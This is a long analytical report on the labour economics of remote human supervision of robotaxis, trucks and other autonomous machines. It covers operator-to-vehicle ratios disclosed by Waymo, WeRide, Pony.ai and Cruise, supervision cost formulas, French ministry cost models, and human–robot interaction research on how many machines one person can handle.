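# The Economics of Human Supervision of Autonomous Systems: Operator-to-Robot Ratios and the Cost of Oversight

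## What remote supervisors do and how their numbers are counted

Robotaxis, driverless trucks, sidewalk delivery robots, warehouse arms and software agents do most of their work without anyone at the controls, but the companies that run them still pay staff to answer requests for help, free stuck machines and check results. The operator-to-robot ratio is the number of machines each of these people covers, and it largely determines the cost of supervision per machine. A company with one supervisor per vehicle spends about as much on labour as it would on drivers, and with one per forty vehicles it spends about a fortieth of that. Much of the public information about this work comes from US driverless-vehicle developers' replies in early 2026 to a senator's questions.

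Motional, a robotaxi developer with a support centre in Las Vegas, described a typical case in a letter to Senator Edward J. Markey on 3 March 2026. A driverless car reaches a pick-up area where the lane is blocked. The software stops the car and sends the support centre a request for help, with a description of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent looks at the scene and either approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to reach the outer lane and pass the obstruction. The software checks the surroundings again just before the car moves, and if an object has entered the path, the car stays put regardless of what the agent suggested. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car remains stopped and Motional may send field staff.

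Waymo, which runs more than 3,000 robotaxis in six US cities, gave Markey a similar account with more detail on timing. An agent's answer reaches the car within seconds, on average. The software keeps control in the meantime, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the problem before the agent replies. Waymo also described a recorded case in which a car held back from an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road cleared, the car reversed to make room, the agent proposed that it merge again, and it did.

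This last check does not catch every bad answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's staff on the companies' replies, cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

### Forms of supervision

The exchange over the blocked lane is an example of remote assistance, in which a person off site gives advice or approval when the machine requests it, and the machine keeps control. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, compared its specialists to the dispatchers who already advise human truck drivers. Aurora also requires its trucks to stay safe if no specialist responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. At May Mobility, which also replied to Markey, agents can only suggest or approve driving choices outside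 the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, and have no access to steering or brakes.

The tasks vary widely even within one company. Waymo's agents may check whether a car is empty or clean, which takes little judgement, or propose a path around an obstacle, which takes more. Agents answer only the types of request they are certified to handle. They are not assigned particular cars, and after each answer they return to a general pool to take the next request from any car.

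In continuous monitoring, a person watches the machine all the time and must notice trouble without a prompt, as a safety driver does behind the wheel of a test car. The work costs the same on an uneventful day as on a bad one because the company is paying for the person's attention. Waymo's head of operations, a former naval aviator, rejected a comparison between his agents and aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight for its whole duration. Some companies' remote work is harder to classify as either monitoring or responding to requests. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi subsidiary, wrote that its remote staff monitor the fleet but play no part in the driving until a request arrives. Tesla's staff watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns them one.

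Of the seven companies, only Tesla allows remote driving, in which a person off site moves the vehicle directly. Its staff may take control only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less and every other remedy has failed, and they can then drive it at no more than 10 mph. Tesla allows this so that a car stopped in an awkward place doesn't have to wait for a first responder or a field employee to move it. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training. A person driving one car remotely can't help any other, so even rare sessions take up far more staff time than a quick approval.

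On-site teams handle problems that nobody can fix over a network connection. Tiancheng Lou, chief technology officer of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, told investors on its *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that the company's rescue teams reach a car in trouble within minutes. He also contrasted driving, which a system has to get right the first time, with AI coding, where a system can try, fail and correct itself several times and people look at the final result. This difference explains why another form of supervision, the review of finished work, hardly applies to cars. Review suits software agents because someone can often undo their mistakes before they do harm, but a vehicle supervisor has to act while the vehicle is operating.

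Most operators mix these forms, and job titles do not always show it. Waymo's remote assistance agents include an Event Response Team, whose members respond to collisions, talk to police and riders, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. A collision may occupy one of them for far longer than the few seconds Waymo says a request typically takes, but a single staff total includes both these workers and the agents who answer requests.

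### What a ratio can count

Machines per supervisor, written N, is the number of machines divided by the number of supervisors on duty at a given moment. Companies often write it the other way round, as 1:40 or three people per hundred vehicles, but a higher ratio always means more machines per person. The definition leaves open which machines and which people to count, and companies seldom specify either.

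The machines counted in a ratio may be the whole fleet or only the vehicles in service. A fleet includes cars that are charging, being cleaned or waiting for repair, and these seldom need a remote agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a company post of 17 February, reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, and more than four million miles of driving a week. Dividing the fleet by the agents gives 43 vehicles per agent. But four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles in an average hour. If a car in service averages 15 mph, including stops, about 1,600 cars are out at once, or about 23 per agent on duty. An average of 12 mph would give 28, and 20 mph would give 17. These speeds are assumptions, and more cars will be out in the evening peak than in the average hour, but the number of working cars per agent is probably closer to half of 43 than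 to 43.

An operator-to-robot ratio may count only the people on duty or everyone on the payroll. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days and three days a week, for an average of 42 hours. Four of them fill one post, before any allowance for holidays or illness. Tesla's staff typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift in the seat, so at five shifts a week a permanent post would need about four and a half people. If Waymo's schedules are similar, it would need roughly 280 to 315 employees to keep 70 people on duty, and its ratio would be about 10 vehicles per employee instead of 43 per person on duty.

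Breaks cause a smaller discrepancy. May Mobility's agents work eight-and-a-quarter-hour shifts that include 80 minutes of breaks, so counting everyone on shift overstates the number available to answer by nearly a fifth.

Staffing figures also depend on whose work is counted. On Pony.ai's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), an analyst asked how the company achieved its efficiency, mentioning remote assistance, charging and maintenance together. Lou replied that Pony.ai needs only three people for every 100 robotaxis to keep daily operations running, or about 33 vehicles per person. He had just described cars that return to a depot, find a free charger and park themselves without help, and he did not say whether the three include remote assistants. Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics trade paper, had reported a few months earlier that Pony.ai had 20 vehicles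 per remote operator, or five remote operators per 100 cars. So either Lou left the remote staff out or the remote ratio had risen well above 20 since the spring. Lou said on the same call that the ratio for the remote and ground teams had improved significantly, but gave no number.

The robot and staff counts must also come from the same date, because fleets are growing quickly. Pony.ai had just over 1,700 robotaxis in May 2026 and 2,000 by its next quarterly call. Dividing the later fleet by the earlier staff count would raise the company's ratio by almost 18% without any change in how supervisors work. Waymo's only published staff count dates from February 2026, so it cannot be used with a later fleet count.

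### The ratios reported so far

Waymo never published an operator-to-vehicle ratio, and its letter to Markey lists such ratios as confidential business information. The same letter, however, contains both numbers needed to calculate one. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* noted that the company had not disclosed such figures until that week. According to Elektroniktidningen, the newsletter AV Market Strategist did the division and got 43 vehicles per operator.

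WeRide, a Chinese competitor, said on its earnings call of 23 March 2026 that its remote assistance ratio had gone from 1:10 in 2024 to 1:40, according to AllMind's transcript, *WRD Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. On its next call, in May, WeRide (2026) repeated the 1:40 figure but called it a "remote safety officer ratio" and put the earlier level at between 1:10 and 1:20. It added that its operations abroad had not reached 1:40 yet.

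WeRide has not said what it counts in its 1:40 ratio. It had about 1,000 robotaxis in China at the end of April. If the ratio is the fleet divided by the supervisors on duty, about 25 people cover those cars at any moment. If it is the fleet divided by all the supervisors employed, the whole team is about 25 people and perhaps six are on duty.

Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi subsidiary that halted its driverless service in October 2023, shows how widely reported staffing ratios can differ. The company told CNBC that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars (Kolodny, 2023, *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles*). In the same week, the New York Times reported that Cruise's operations staff came to 1.5 workers per vehicle, or about 0.7 vehicles per worker (Mickle, Metz and Lu, 2023, *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless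 Race. It Got Ugly*). Both figures can be true because the first counts remote assistants and the second counts a much larger operations staff.

| Operator | Vehicles per person | Date | Source | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 43 | February 2026 | Division of two figures from Waymo | Whole fleet; remote agents on duty worldwide, including the Event Response Team |
| WeRide, China | 40 | March 2026, repeated in May | WeRide | "Remote safety officers"; vehicles and staff not defined |
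| WeRide, Saudi Arabia | 3 | Spring 2026 | Elektroniktidningen | Remote operators; not defined further |
| Pony.ai, remote operators | 20 | Spring 2026 | Elektroniktidningen | Remote operators; not defined further |
| Pony.ai, daily operations | about 33 | Second-quarter 2026 call | *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* | Staff for daily operations; remote assistants possibly left out |
| Cruise, remote assistants | 15 to 20 | November 2023 | Kolodny | Driverless cars per remote assistant |
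| Cruise, all operations staff | about 0.7 | November 2023 | Mickle, Metz and Lu | Vehicles per operations worker |

The Waymo row is the only one where outsiders can be confident what was counted in both the numerator and the denominator. Its ratio probably makes Waymo look better than it should, because it counts the whole fleet. WeRide's figure of 40 may be equal to Waymo's, better or much worse. The claim that the two companies are now even, which Elektroniktidningen took from the newsletter, is based on little more than two similar numbers.

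Elektroniktidningen acknowledged that the two companies drive in different places and that their services surely differ in many details, but still took the ratio as a measure of how mature the technology is. That is hard to accept because WeRide reported 40 cars per person in China and had three per person in Saudi Arabia at about the same time. WeRide's software may do worse on unfamiliar roads. But a new operation also starts with few cars and still needs a supervisor, and a local regulator may insist on more staff, so the low ratio may not reflect how well the cars drive.

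### The missing request rate

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox 14 questions about their remote staff, including how often vehicles request assistance per mile or per trip and in what share of cases the human input changes the driving plan. His office followed up in March. Its main finding was that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request assistance, which an outsider would want to know to judge how far the vehicles can manage alone. It also found that only Waymo employs remote agents abroad, that many of Waymo's agents hold no US driving licence, that transmission delays differ widely between companies, and that the school bus incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances about unsafe advice.

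The companies gave different reasons for refusing. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that its rate changes constantly, that companies have no common way of measuring it and that publishing it could mislead. Nuro, which develops driverless technology for other firms' vehicles, cited security and confidentiality. Tesla skipped the question and wrote at the end of its letter that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Motional gave a breakdown instead of a rate. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The mix of problems its cars need help with has changed, but the total number of interactions could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

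Waymo made the most substantial argument. Its cars send requests even when they could proceed with confidence, and most requests lapse before anyone answers them, so Waymo holds that the raw number is not material to how well the system performs. This is partly right. A cautious design will produce many requests that take little labour, and Markey's staff are too quick to treat frequent contact as proof that the cars are not really autonomous. But the objection applies only to the number of requests sent. Waymo also withheld how many requests an agent answered and how many answers changed the car's plan, which Markey had asked for too.

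Without such a number, it is hard to judge autonomy from the ratio alone. If each Waymo agent on duty covers 43 cars and is busy half the time, each car gets about 42 seconds of attention an hour. That could be four quick approvals or one path around a roadworks site. If the agents are busy only a tenth of the time, each car gets about eight seconds an hour. Each of these cases fits 70 people and 3,000 vehicles, and Waymo has not published how busy its agents are.

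Cruise is the only robotaxi company whose figures are enough to calculate how busy its remote assistants were. Its spokesperson told Kolodny that remote assistance was in session for 2% to 4% of the time a car was on the road. With 15 to 20 cars per assistant, each assistant would have been busy for 30% to 80% of a shift.

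## How the ratio sets labour cost per mile or task

Cruise's session times show how busy its remote assistants were, but not what they cost the company. Two formulas give that cost. The first uses only a wage and a ratio, and the second shows what determines the ratio.

### The formulas

Let w be the loaded wage, which is everything an hour of a supervisor's time on duty costs the employer, including benefits, breaks, training and workspace. As before, N is the number of machines per supervisor on duty, here counting only machines in service. One supervisor-hour then covers N machine-hours, so:

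supervision cost per machine-hour = w / N

With a loaded wage of $30 and 20 machines per person, each hour that a machine runs costs $1.50 in supervision.

N depends on how much help the machines need and how busy the supervisors are. The request rate, λ (lambda), is the number of times an hour that one machine needs a person. The handling time, s, is the number of hours a request takes up, including the time a person needs to understand the situation. Occupancy, ρ (rho), is the share of on-duty time that a supervisor spends on requests. In one hour N machines make N × λ requests, and these take N × λ × s hours to handle. A supervisor who spends a share ρ of the hour on requests supplies ρ hours, so N × λ × s = ρ. Rearranging this, and putting the result into w/N, gives:

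N = ρ / (λs)

supervision cost per machine-hour = wλs / ρ

Suppose a warehouse arm makes 600 picks an hour and needs help with one in 200, for 30 seconds each time. That is three requests an hour, or 90 seconds of help. If supervisors are busy half the time, each can cover 20 arms. At $30 an hour, supervision costs $1.50 per arm per hour, or a quarter of a cent per pick.

Halving the wage, the request rate or the handling time halves the cost, and so does doubling occupancy. But fewer requests save money only if the company schedules fewer people. If 20 people stay on duty while requests fall by half, occupancy halves and the cost does not change. Occupancy cannot rise to 100%, because requests arrive irregularly and some would then wait a long time. A large pool of supervisors can run closer to that limit than a small one.

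The result is only as accurate as the request rate used to calculate it. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by the researcher Noah Goodall of the remote staff needed if every car in the US drove itself. He assumed one request per 397 hours of driving and five minutes per request, and arrived at 19,072 operators working in shifts. On those assumptions, one person who was always busy could cover 4,764 cars. Waymo and WeRide report about 40 per person, roughly a hundredth of that. Idle time explains some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the 397-hour figure, which is how often Waymo's automated system disengaged, or stopped driving, during tests in California in 2018. Driverless cars also request advice in many situations where the system would not have disengaged.

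The supervision cost per mile is the hourly cost divided by the machine's average speed, including stops. At the same wage and ratio, a delivery robot that averages 3 mph costs four times as much per mile to supervise as a car that averages 12 mph. This holds when staffing does not depend on the number of calls for help, as in continuous monitoring. If obstacles along the route cause the calls, it makes more sense to count them per mile. A machine that needs help r times per mile costs w × r × s / ρ per mile to supervise, regardless of its speed.

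The supervision cost of a trip is the cost per mile times all the miles driven for it, including the empty miles to the pick-up. For software agents, the natural unit is the task. If a person spends three minutes on each task and is busy 80% of the time, supervision costs about $1.88 a task at $30 an hour, however long the agent takes to finish.

### Why the savings shrink

Because N is in the denominator, the first few machines added to each supervisor's load account for nearly all the labour savings. *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026), a transit-planning paper, puts a taxi driver's wage at $16.67 an hour, or $1.39 a mile at 12 mph, and the cost of owning and running a new car at $0.82 a mile. The table applies the same wage and speed to a remote supervisor, whose cost per vehicle mile soon falls below the car's as N rises.

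| Cars in service per supervisor | Share of one wage per car-hour | Supervision per mile | Supervision plus the car, per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $1.39 | $2.21 |
| 2 | 50% | $0.69 | $1.51 |
| 5 | 20% | $0.28 | $1.10 |
| 10 | 10% | $0.14 | $0.96 |
| 20 | 5% | $0.07 | $0.89 |
| 40 | 2.5% | $0.035 | $0.85 |
| 100 | 1% | $0.014 | $0.83 |

Going from one car per supervisor to ten cuts the wage bill by 90%, or $1.25 a mile. Going from ten to 40 saves another 7.5% of the original wage, about ten cents. Going from 40 to 100 saves only 1.5%, about two cents, although each supervisor covers two and a half times as many cars. The 82 cents is for an ordinary new car. A robotaxi also carries sensors and computers, so supervision is a smaller share of its cost than the share in the last column.

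A drop in the ratio is expensive when it is already low, because each person's wage is spread over few cars. A company that slips from ten cars per person to five adds as much labour cost per car as it could ever save by going from ten to an unlimited number.

The formulas also leave out the cost of machines waiting for a person. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated freight vehicles whose remote drivers could switch to another vehicle between trips. With 0.6 drivers per vehicle, or about 1.7 vehicles per person, labour cost fell by 40%, as w/N predicts, but vehicles sometimes queued for a free driver and the day's work took longer. The paper treats the best ratio as the one at which the wages saved still outweigh the delay, so it depends on what an hour of delay costs the fleet operator. Each additional vehicle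 per person saves less in wages than the last, so at high ratios even a small delay can cancel the added saving.

### The cost of one seat

Aurora's and Tesla's schedules imply four to four and a half people for each seat staffed day and night, and May Mobility's imply more. May Mobility's letter to Markey lists 6 hours 55 minutes of active work in a shift of 7 hours 45 minutes, excluding lunch. Five such shifts cover 34.6 of the week's 168 hours, so a seat staffed day and night would need 4.9 people, or 5.3 if each takes four weeks' leave a year. May Mobility's own agents work only in the daytime. Handovers add to the hours needed. Waymo's typical shifts run from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., so the one-hour overlaps bring the rostered time for 24 hours of cover to 27 hours.

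None of the seven companies that answered Markey gave wages. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2025), a set of reference costs from the French transport ministry, assumes that a driver costs €40,000 a year, including employer charges, and that a remote operator costs 25% more because the job requires special training as well as a licence for the type of vehicle. The operator therefore costs €50,000 a year, or about €31 an hour over France's statutory 1,607 hours. The ministry adds €10,000 a year for each workstation and €5,000 for its premises. If the workstation is in use day and night, this adds less than €2 an hour, for a total of about €33.

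This is probably a little low for a loaded wage. If agents get breaks like May Mobility's, pay per hour in the seat is 12% higher than pay per hour on the payroll. Training at Motional takes about 60 days, which adds about €4 to the cost of each hour worked if those are working days and an agent stays two years. With breaks and training included, the loaded wage is about €41 an hour.

### What Waymo's supervision costs

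Waymo's figures for February 2026 are enough to calculate paid time per mile without deciding which cars to count in the ratio. Seventy agents on duty for 168 hours a week make 11,760 agent-hours. Spread across the week's four million miles and 400,000 trips, this is 10.6 seconds of paid time per mile, or about 1.8 minutes per trip. Each agent-hour covers 340 miles and 34 trips.

Using the fleet ratio of 43 cars per agent, as if every car were driving at 15 mph, would give less than six seconds of agent time per mile, which is too low by almost half.

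Each $10 of hourly wage adds 2.9 cents a mile and 29 cents a trip to the cost of supervision. At the ministry's €33, supervision costs about 10 euro cents a mile and €0.97 a trip. At €41, it costs 12 euro cents and €1.20. The US taxi wage of $16.67 plus the ministry's 25% premium gives 6 US cents a mile and 61 cents a trip, though that wage may leave out benefits.

These figures assume that about 70 people are on duty at all hours and that all of them earn the same. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where pay is lower, so the true cost is probably below the French figures. The weekly totals are also minimums ("more than" four million miles and 400,000 trips), so the real cost per mile or trip is slightly lower. However, the 70 do not include the people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars.

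The consultancy BCG, in *Here at last the evolution of the robotaxi* (2026), thinks the total cost could fall as low as 80 US cents per kilometre in the United States, or about $1.29 a mile. At that cost, with Waymo's present staffing and a $21 wage, remote supervision would be about 5% of the total. A consultancy's forecast is weak evidence for what robotaxis will cost, but if the total stayed higher, supervision's share would be smaller than 5%.

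### What the cost models found

Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston's *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (2024) models the costs of a traditional taxi and a robotaxi from the individual jobs and items each service needs. The researchers observed robotaxi services already carrying passengers, reviewed company and public documents, and interviewed 27 experts in the operation and regulation of driverless cars. Nurullaeva collected the taxi data from existing taxi companies (GW Engineering, *Rethinking the Road*, 2024). They started from the jobs because earlier studies had been imprecise about the cost of the technology and about the labour a robotaxi service needs, and the case for automating any task depends on how those two compare (Kaplan, *AI Behind the Wheel*, 2024).

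Kaplan and her co-authors found that labour is still a significant cost for robotaxis, but that a robotaxi costs less to operate than a traditional taxi. Costs were highly sensitive to the number of vehicles per worker when that number was low, and firms reached economies of scale fairly quickly, as one would expect from w/N. The share of time the cars are in use and their annual mileage affected costs most. They concluded that firms should weigh further small savings on labour against the effects on passengers and workers.

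They estimate that a switch from taxis to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, leaving 24 to 43 jobs for every 100. At 20 cars per person, remote supervision would need only about five. Most of the remaining jobs must therefore be outside the remote centre, unless the study assumed far fewer cars per person than companies now report.

The French ministry's model compares a conventional service with an automated one that has the same routes, hours and number of vehicles. An industry group of transport operators and technology firms agreed on the rough size of most of the costs, with 2030 in mind, and the ministry describes the results as exploratory. The simpler version of the model assumes a fleet of ten vehicles and varies the number of vehicles per remote operator and per on-site operator (the person who goes to a stuck vehicle).

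A passenger-car service with one on-site operator per ten cars costs 63% more than a conventional service if each car has its own remote operator, 26% less if each remote operator supervises five cars, and 37% less if each supervises ten. Going from one car to five per remote operator lowers the cost by 89 percentage points, while going from five to ten lowers it by only 11. Remote staffing cost is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of cars per remote operator, so it still accounts for about 11 points at ten cars, and removing remote staff entirely would raise the saving to about 48%. If the on-site and remote ratios are the same, the service costs as much as a conventional one at about four cars per person. Larger vehicles save less because the driver's pay is a smaller share of their cost. With ten vehicles per person in both jobs, the saving is 20% for shuttles and 12% for the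 longest buses.

The ministry's assumptions also show how the bill for one car divides up. These annual amounts are recalculated from its unit costs, for ten cars per person in both jobs and with three employees to fill each post:

| Item, per car and year | Cost |
|---|---|
| Drivers the service no longer needs | €120,000 saved |
| On-site staff | €18,000 |
| Remote staff, with workstation and premises | €16,500 |
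| Software licence and updates | €12,000 |
| Daily preparation and checks at the depot | about €5,700 |
| Driving system, over ten years | €5,000 |
| Extra maintenance | €5,000 |
| Start-up cost of the service, over ten years | €3,000 |

The new costs come to about €65,000, so the service saves roughly €55,000 per car, which matches the ministry's 37%. If each remote operator covered 40 cars instead of ten and nothing else changed, remote staff would cost about €4,100 per car, less than every other item in the list except the start-up cost. The software licence costs more than remote staff once each remote operator covers more than about 14 cars.

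### Field staff, cleaning and idle cars

A taxi driver does many jobs besides driving. When a company removes the driver, it splits the work among remote operators, customer support, fleet maintenance and people who coordinate incident response, as Kaplan told the Nashville Scene in an article quoted by GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025). The ratio that companies like to quote covers only the remote operators.

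Cruise's two staffing figures, 15 to 20 cars per remote assistant and 1.5 operations workers per car, allow a rough estimate of remote assistants' share of operations staff. If the first figure counted only assistants on duty and each seat needed five people, Cruise employed a quarter to a third of a remote assistant per car, which would be 17% to 22% of its operations staff. Waymo told Markey that its remote agents were "a relatively small portion" of the people supporting its fleet, who also included mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and depot managers. Waymo had a reason to emphasize local jobs because the senator was worried about jobs abroad, but its claim fits the Cruise figures.

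Cleaning and checks can cost more than remote supervision, though they are easy to overlook because each car needs little of either. The French ministry allows one hour of depot work per vehicle per day. Waymo's 70 agents supply 1,680 hours a day for 3,000 cars, or 34 minutes of remote supervision per car. Even with the ministry's 25% premium for remote operators, a daily depot hour for each car would cost about 40% more than Waymo's remote staff. Delivery robots need this work too. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the economics of delivery robots, describes robots that start each day at a central hub, where employees clean them, do routine maintenance and run diagnostic tests before remote operators take over.

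On the ministry's figures, a field visit costs as much as 12 remote answers. The ministry assumes that a remote intervention takes three minutes and a visit takes 30, including travel, and that an hour of field work costs 1.5 times a driver's wage because of equipment and transport. If more than about one request in 12 needs a visit, field staff cost more than remote staff even when both are equally busy. The ministry's central assumption is one in 20, but field crews are harder to keep busy because they have to be near the cars, while a remote agent in Arizona can answer a car in any city.

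The ministry's more detailed model shows how much this matters. Instead of fixing the ratios, it calculates how many people a fleet of ten cars needs from the rate at which cars call for help and the share of the time that the operator will accept having no one free to respond. For one call per car per hour, which amounts to half a person's work at the remote centre, it gives these results:

| Time without a free operator that the service accepts | Remote operators | On-site operators | Cost against a service with drivers | The same, if on-site staff also serve other transport |
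|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 3 | +19% | −12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 3 | +9% | −22% |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 2 | −13% | −33% |
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 1 | −24% | −33% |

In the strictest case, sharing the on-site team with other services improves the result by 31 points. Then halving the remote team from four to two improves it by another 21 points, so sharing the on-site team matters more than cutting remote staff.

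With on-site staff shared and two remote operators, cutting the rate of calls from one an hour to one every ten hours raises the saving only from 33% to 35%. A further hundredfold cut adds nothing. Following French rules for the job, the model always has at least two remote operators, so a fleet of ten cars cannot exceed five cars per operator, however reliable the cars become.

DGITM may also have understated the staffing. The document says the service stops as soon as every remote operator is busy, but its published numbers match a looser rule, under which the service stops only when more cars are calling than there are operators. Under the stated rule, the first three rows of the table would each need one more remote operator.

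Vehicle use matters more than any of these ratios because some costs depend on time, not distance. A car that stands idle half the day still needs its licence, its sensors and most of its depot work. Waymo's fleet averages about 69,000 miles per car per year (four million a week over 3,000 cars). At that mileage, the ministry's €17,000 a year for the driving system and its licence comes to 25 euro cents a mile, and at half the mileage it comes to 49 cents. The extra 24 cents, which excludes the price of the car itself, is more than twice the cost of remote supervision at the ministry's wage.

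Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019) reported an estimate by Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez that a robotaxi in San Francisco would cost three times as much per mile as owning an older car. They blamed the gap on low use, since taxis were then occupied only about half the time, and added that remote oversight would keep robotaxis uncompetitive unless operators earned well below the minimum wage. Their point about use agrees with what Kaplan and her co-authors found five years later. Their point about pay can hold only if each operator covers very few cars. At Waymo's staffing, paying the remote agents nothing would save between 6 and 12 cents a mile.

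Ridership affects the cost per passenger in the same way when several people share a vehicle. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) estimates that a six-seat minivan shuttle costs $35 to $50 an hour to operate, and finds in a case study of two Atlanta districts that the cost per user falls substantially as more people ride. A shuttle carrying two passengers an hour costs $17.50 to $25 per passenger, and one carrying five costs $7 to $10. A remote supervisor who earns $21 an hour and covers ten shuttles adds about $1 per passenger at two passengers an hour and 42 cents at five. Doubling the supervisor's load to 20 shuttles would save 21 to 53 cents per passenger, while going from two to five passengers an hour would save at least $10.

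## How many machines one person can handle

A company can spread a supervisor's wage only over the number of machines that person can keep working, which researchers in human–robot interaction call fan-out. Most of them have studied it with simulated robots and military drones, and their estimates range from one machine to about a dozen. Waymo has more than a dozen cars on the road for each agent on duty, probably because its agents answer requests and do not have to watch the cars.

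### The fan-out formula

Fan-out depends on two lengths of time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring the robot back to its best. The formula is:

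fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a machine works acceptably for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of help. While it runs, the person has time to help ten other machines, so one person can cover 11. After 22 minutes all 11 have had their two minutes, and the first is due again.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same number by calculating fan-out as one divided by the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Here that share is two minutes in 22, or 9%, so fan-out is 11. The share is λs in the cost formulas, so fan-out is what N would be if occupancy were 100%. Cruise's session times give a fan-out of 25 to 50, more than the 15 to 20 cars that each of its remote assistants covered.

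Neglect time and interaction time both depend on how well the machine has to work. Neglect time gets shorter as the required performance rises, so a fan-out figure means little unless it is reported with the performance standard.

When the machines differ, Crandall and colleagues replace the formula with a test of whether each machine's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to the rest of the team. One machine can make the whole team unmanageable, even if the average neglect time is long enough. Suppose one person supervises ten machines that can each run for 20 minutes without help and an eleventh that can run for only a minute. Whenever the person spends two minutes helping one of the ten, the eleventh drops below standard before the person is free.

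### Why 11 is too many

One person can cover 11 machines only if the machines need help in strict rotation, each one just as the person finishes with the last. In practice, two or three will need help at once, and at other times none will. The table shows one person's results if the time a machine runs before needing help and the time the help takes vary at random around the same averages of 20 minutes and two minutes. Both times are assumed to follow exponential distributions, the usual choice in queueing theory.

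| Machines | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help starts | Machines working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 0.6 minutes | 3.5 |
| 8 | 66% | 2.2 minutes | 6.6 |
| 11 | 84% | 4.3 minutes | 8.4 |
| 15 | 96% | 9.1 minutes | 9.6 |

With 11 machines, a machine waits on average twice as long for help as the help takes, and 8.4 machines are working instead of the ten that would be working if they took turns perfectly. Adding four more machines raises the number working by only 1.3. That number can never pass ten, because one person can give at most 30 two-minute answers an hour and each answer keeps a machine working for 20 minutes. Olsen and Goodrich describe the same plateau, in which adding robots improves the result only until the person is overloaded.

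People may also do worse work well before they are fully busy. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), a paper on drones, cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. With a 70% limit, one person in the example could cover eight machines.

The example's estimate of two minutes of help may also be too low. Olsen and Goodrich split a person's effort into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They thought understanding the situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. Someone who drives robots through their front cameras and switches to a new one sees what is ahead of it, but has to remember or search for what is beside and behind it. Meanwhile, the robot's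 performance can keep falling. If the two minutes cover only the decision and the instruction, and the person needs another minute to understand the situation, fan-out drops from 11 to seven.

Jean Scholtz, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and two co-authors observed operators of off-road vehicles that mostly drove themselves. They counted the interventions in arid and wooded terrain and analysed how long an operator needed to understand the scene (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004), *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*). Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, then used intervention times and the times needed to understand the scene to judge whether one operator could control several vehicles. She concluded that two were feasible in both terrains. She inferred this from timings,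 so it does not show how well people would do with two vehicles over a working day. She also thought that an operator could supervise one vehicle while doing another job, but that it would be hard to keep that person aware of what the vehicle was doing.

A person may also fail to notice that a machine is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine of them officers or officer trainees, each supervise four simulated drones on an attack mission and replan routes as threats and targets changed. Once a participant turned to a drone with a problem, the fix took 82 seconds on average. Before that, the drone waited an average of 35 seconds if the participant was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds if the participant was free but had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the drones' total delay, which includes the time spent on fixes, in the easier of two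 half-hour sessions and 72% in the harder one.

Cummings and Mitchell added these waits to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Adding two minutes of waiting reduces the number of machines in the example from 11 to six. With the measured delays, the number of drones one person was predicted to handle fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display participants used. These percentages are more useful than the delays in seconds, because the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, but only three people tried each display. The new formula is also a crude correction, since it counts a machine's wait as if it took up the person's time, when the person is actually helping another machine or, if nobody has noticed the problem, doing nothing.

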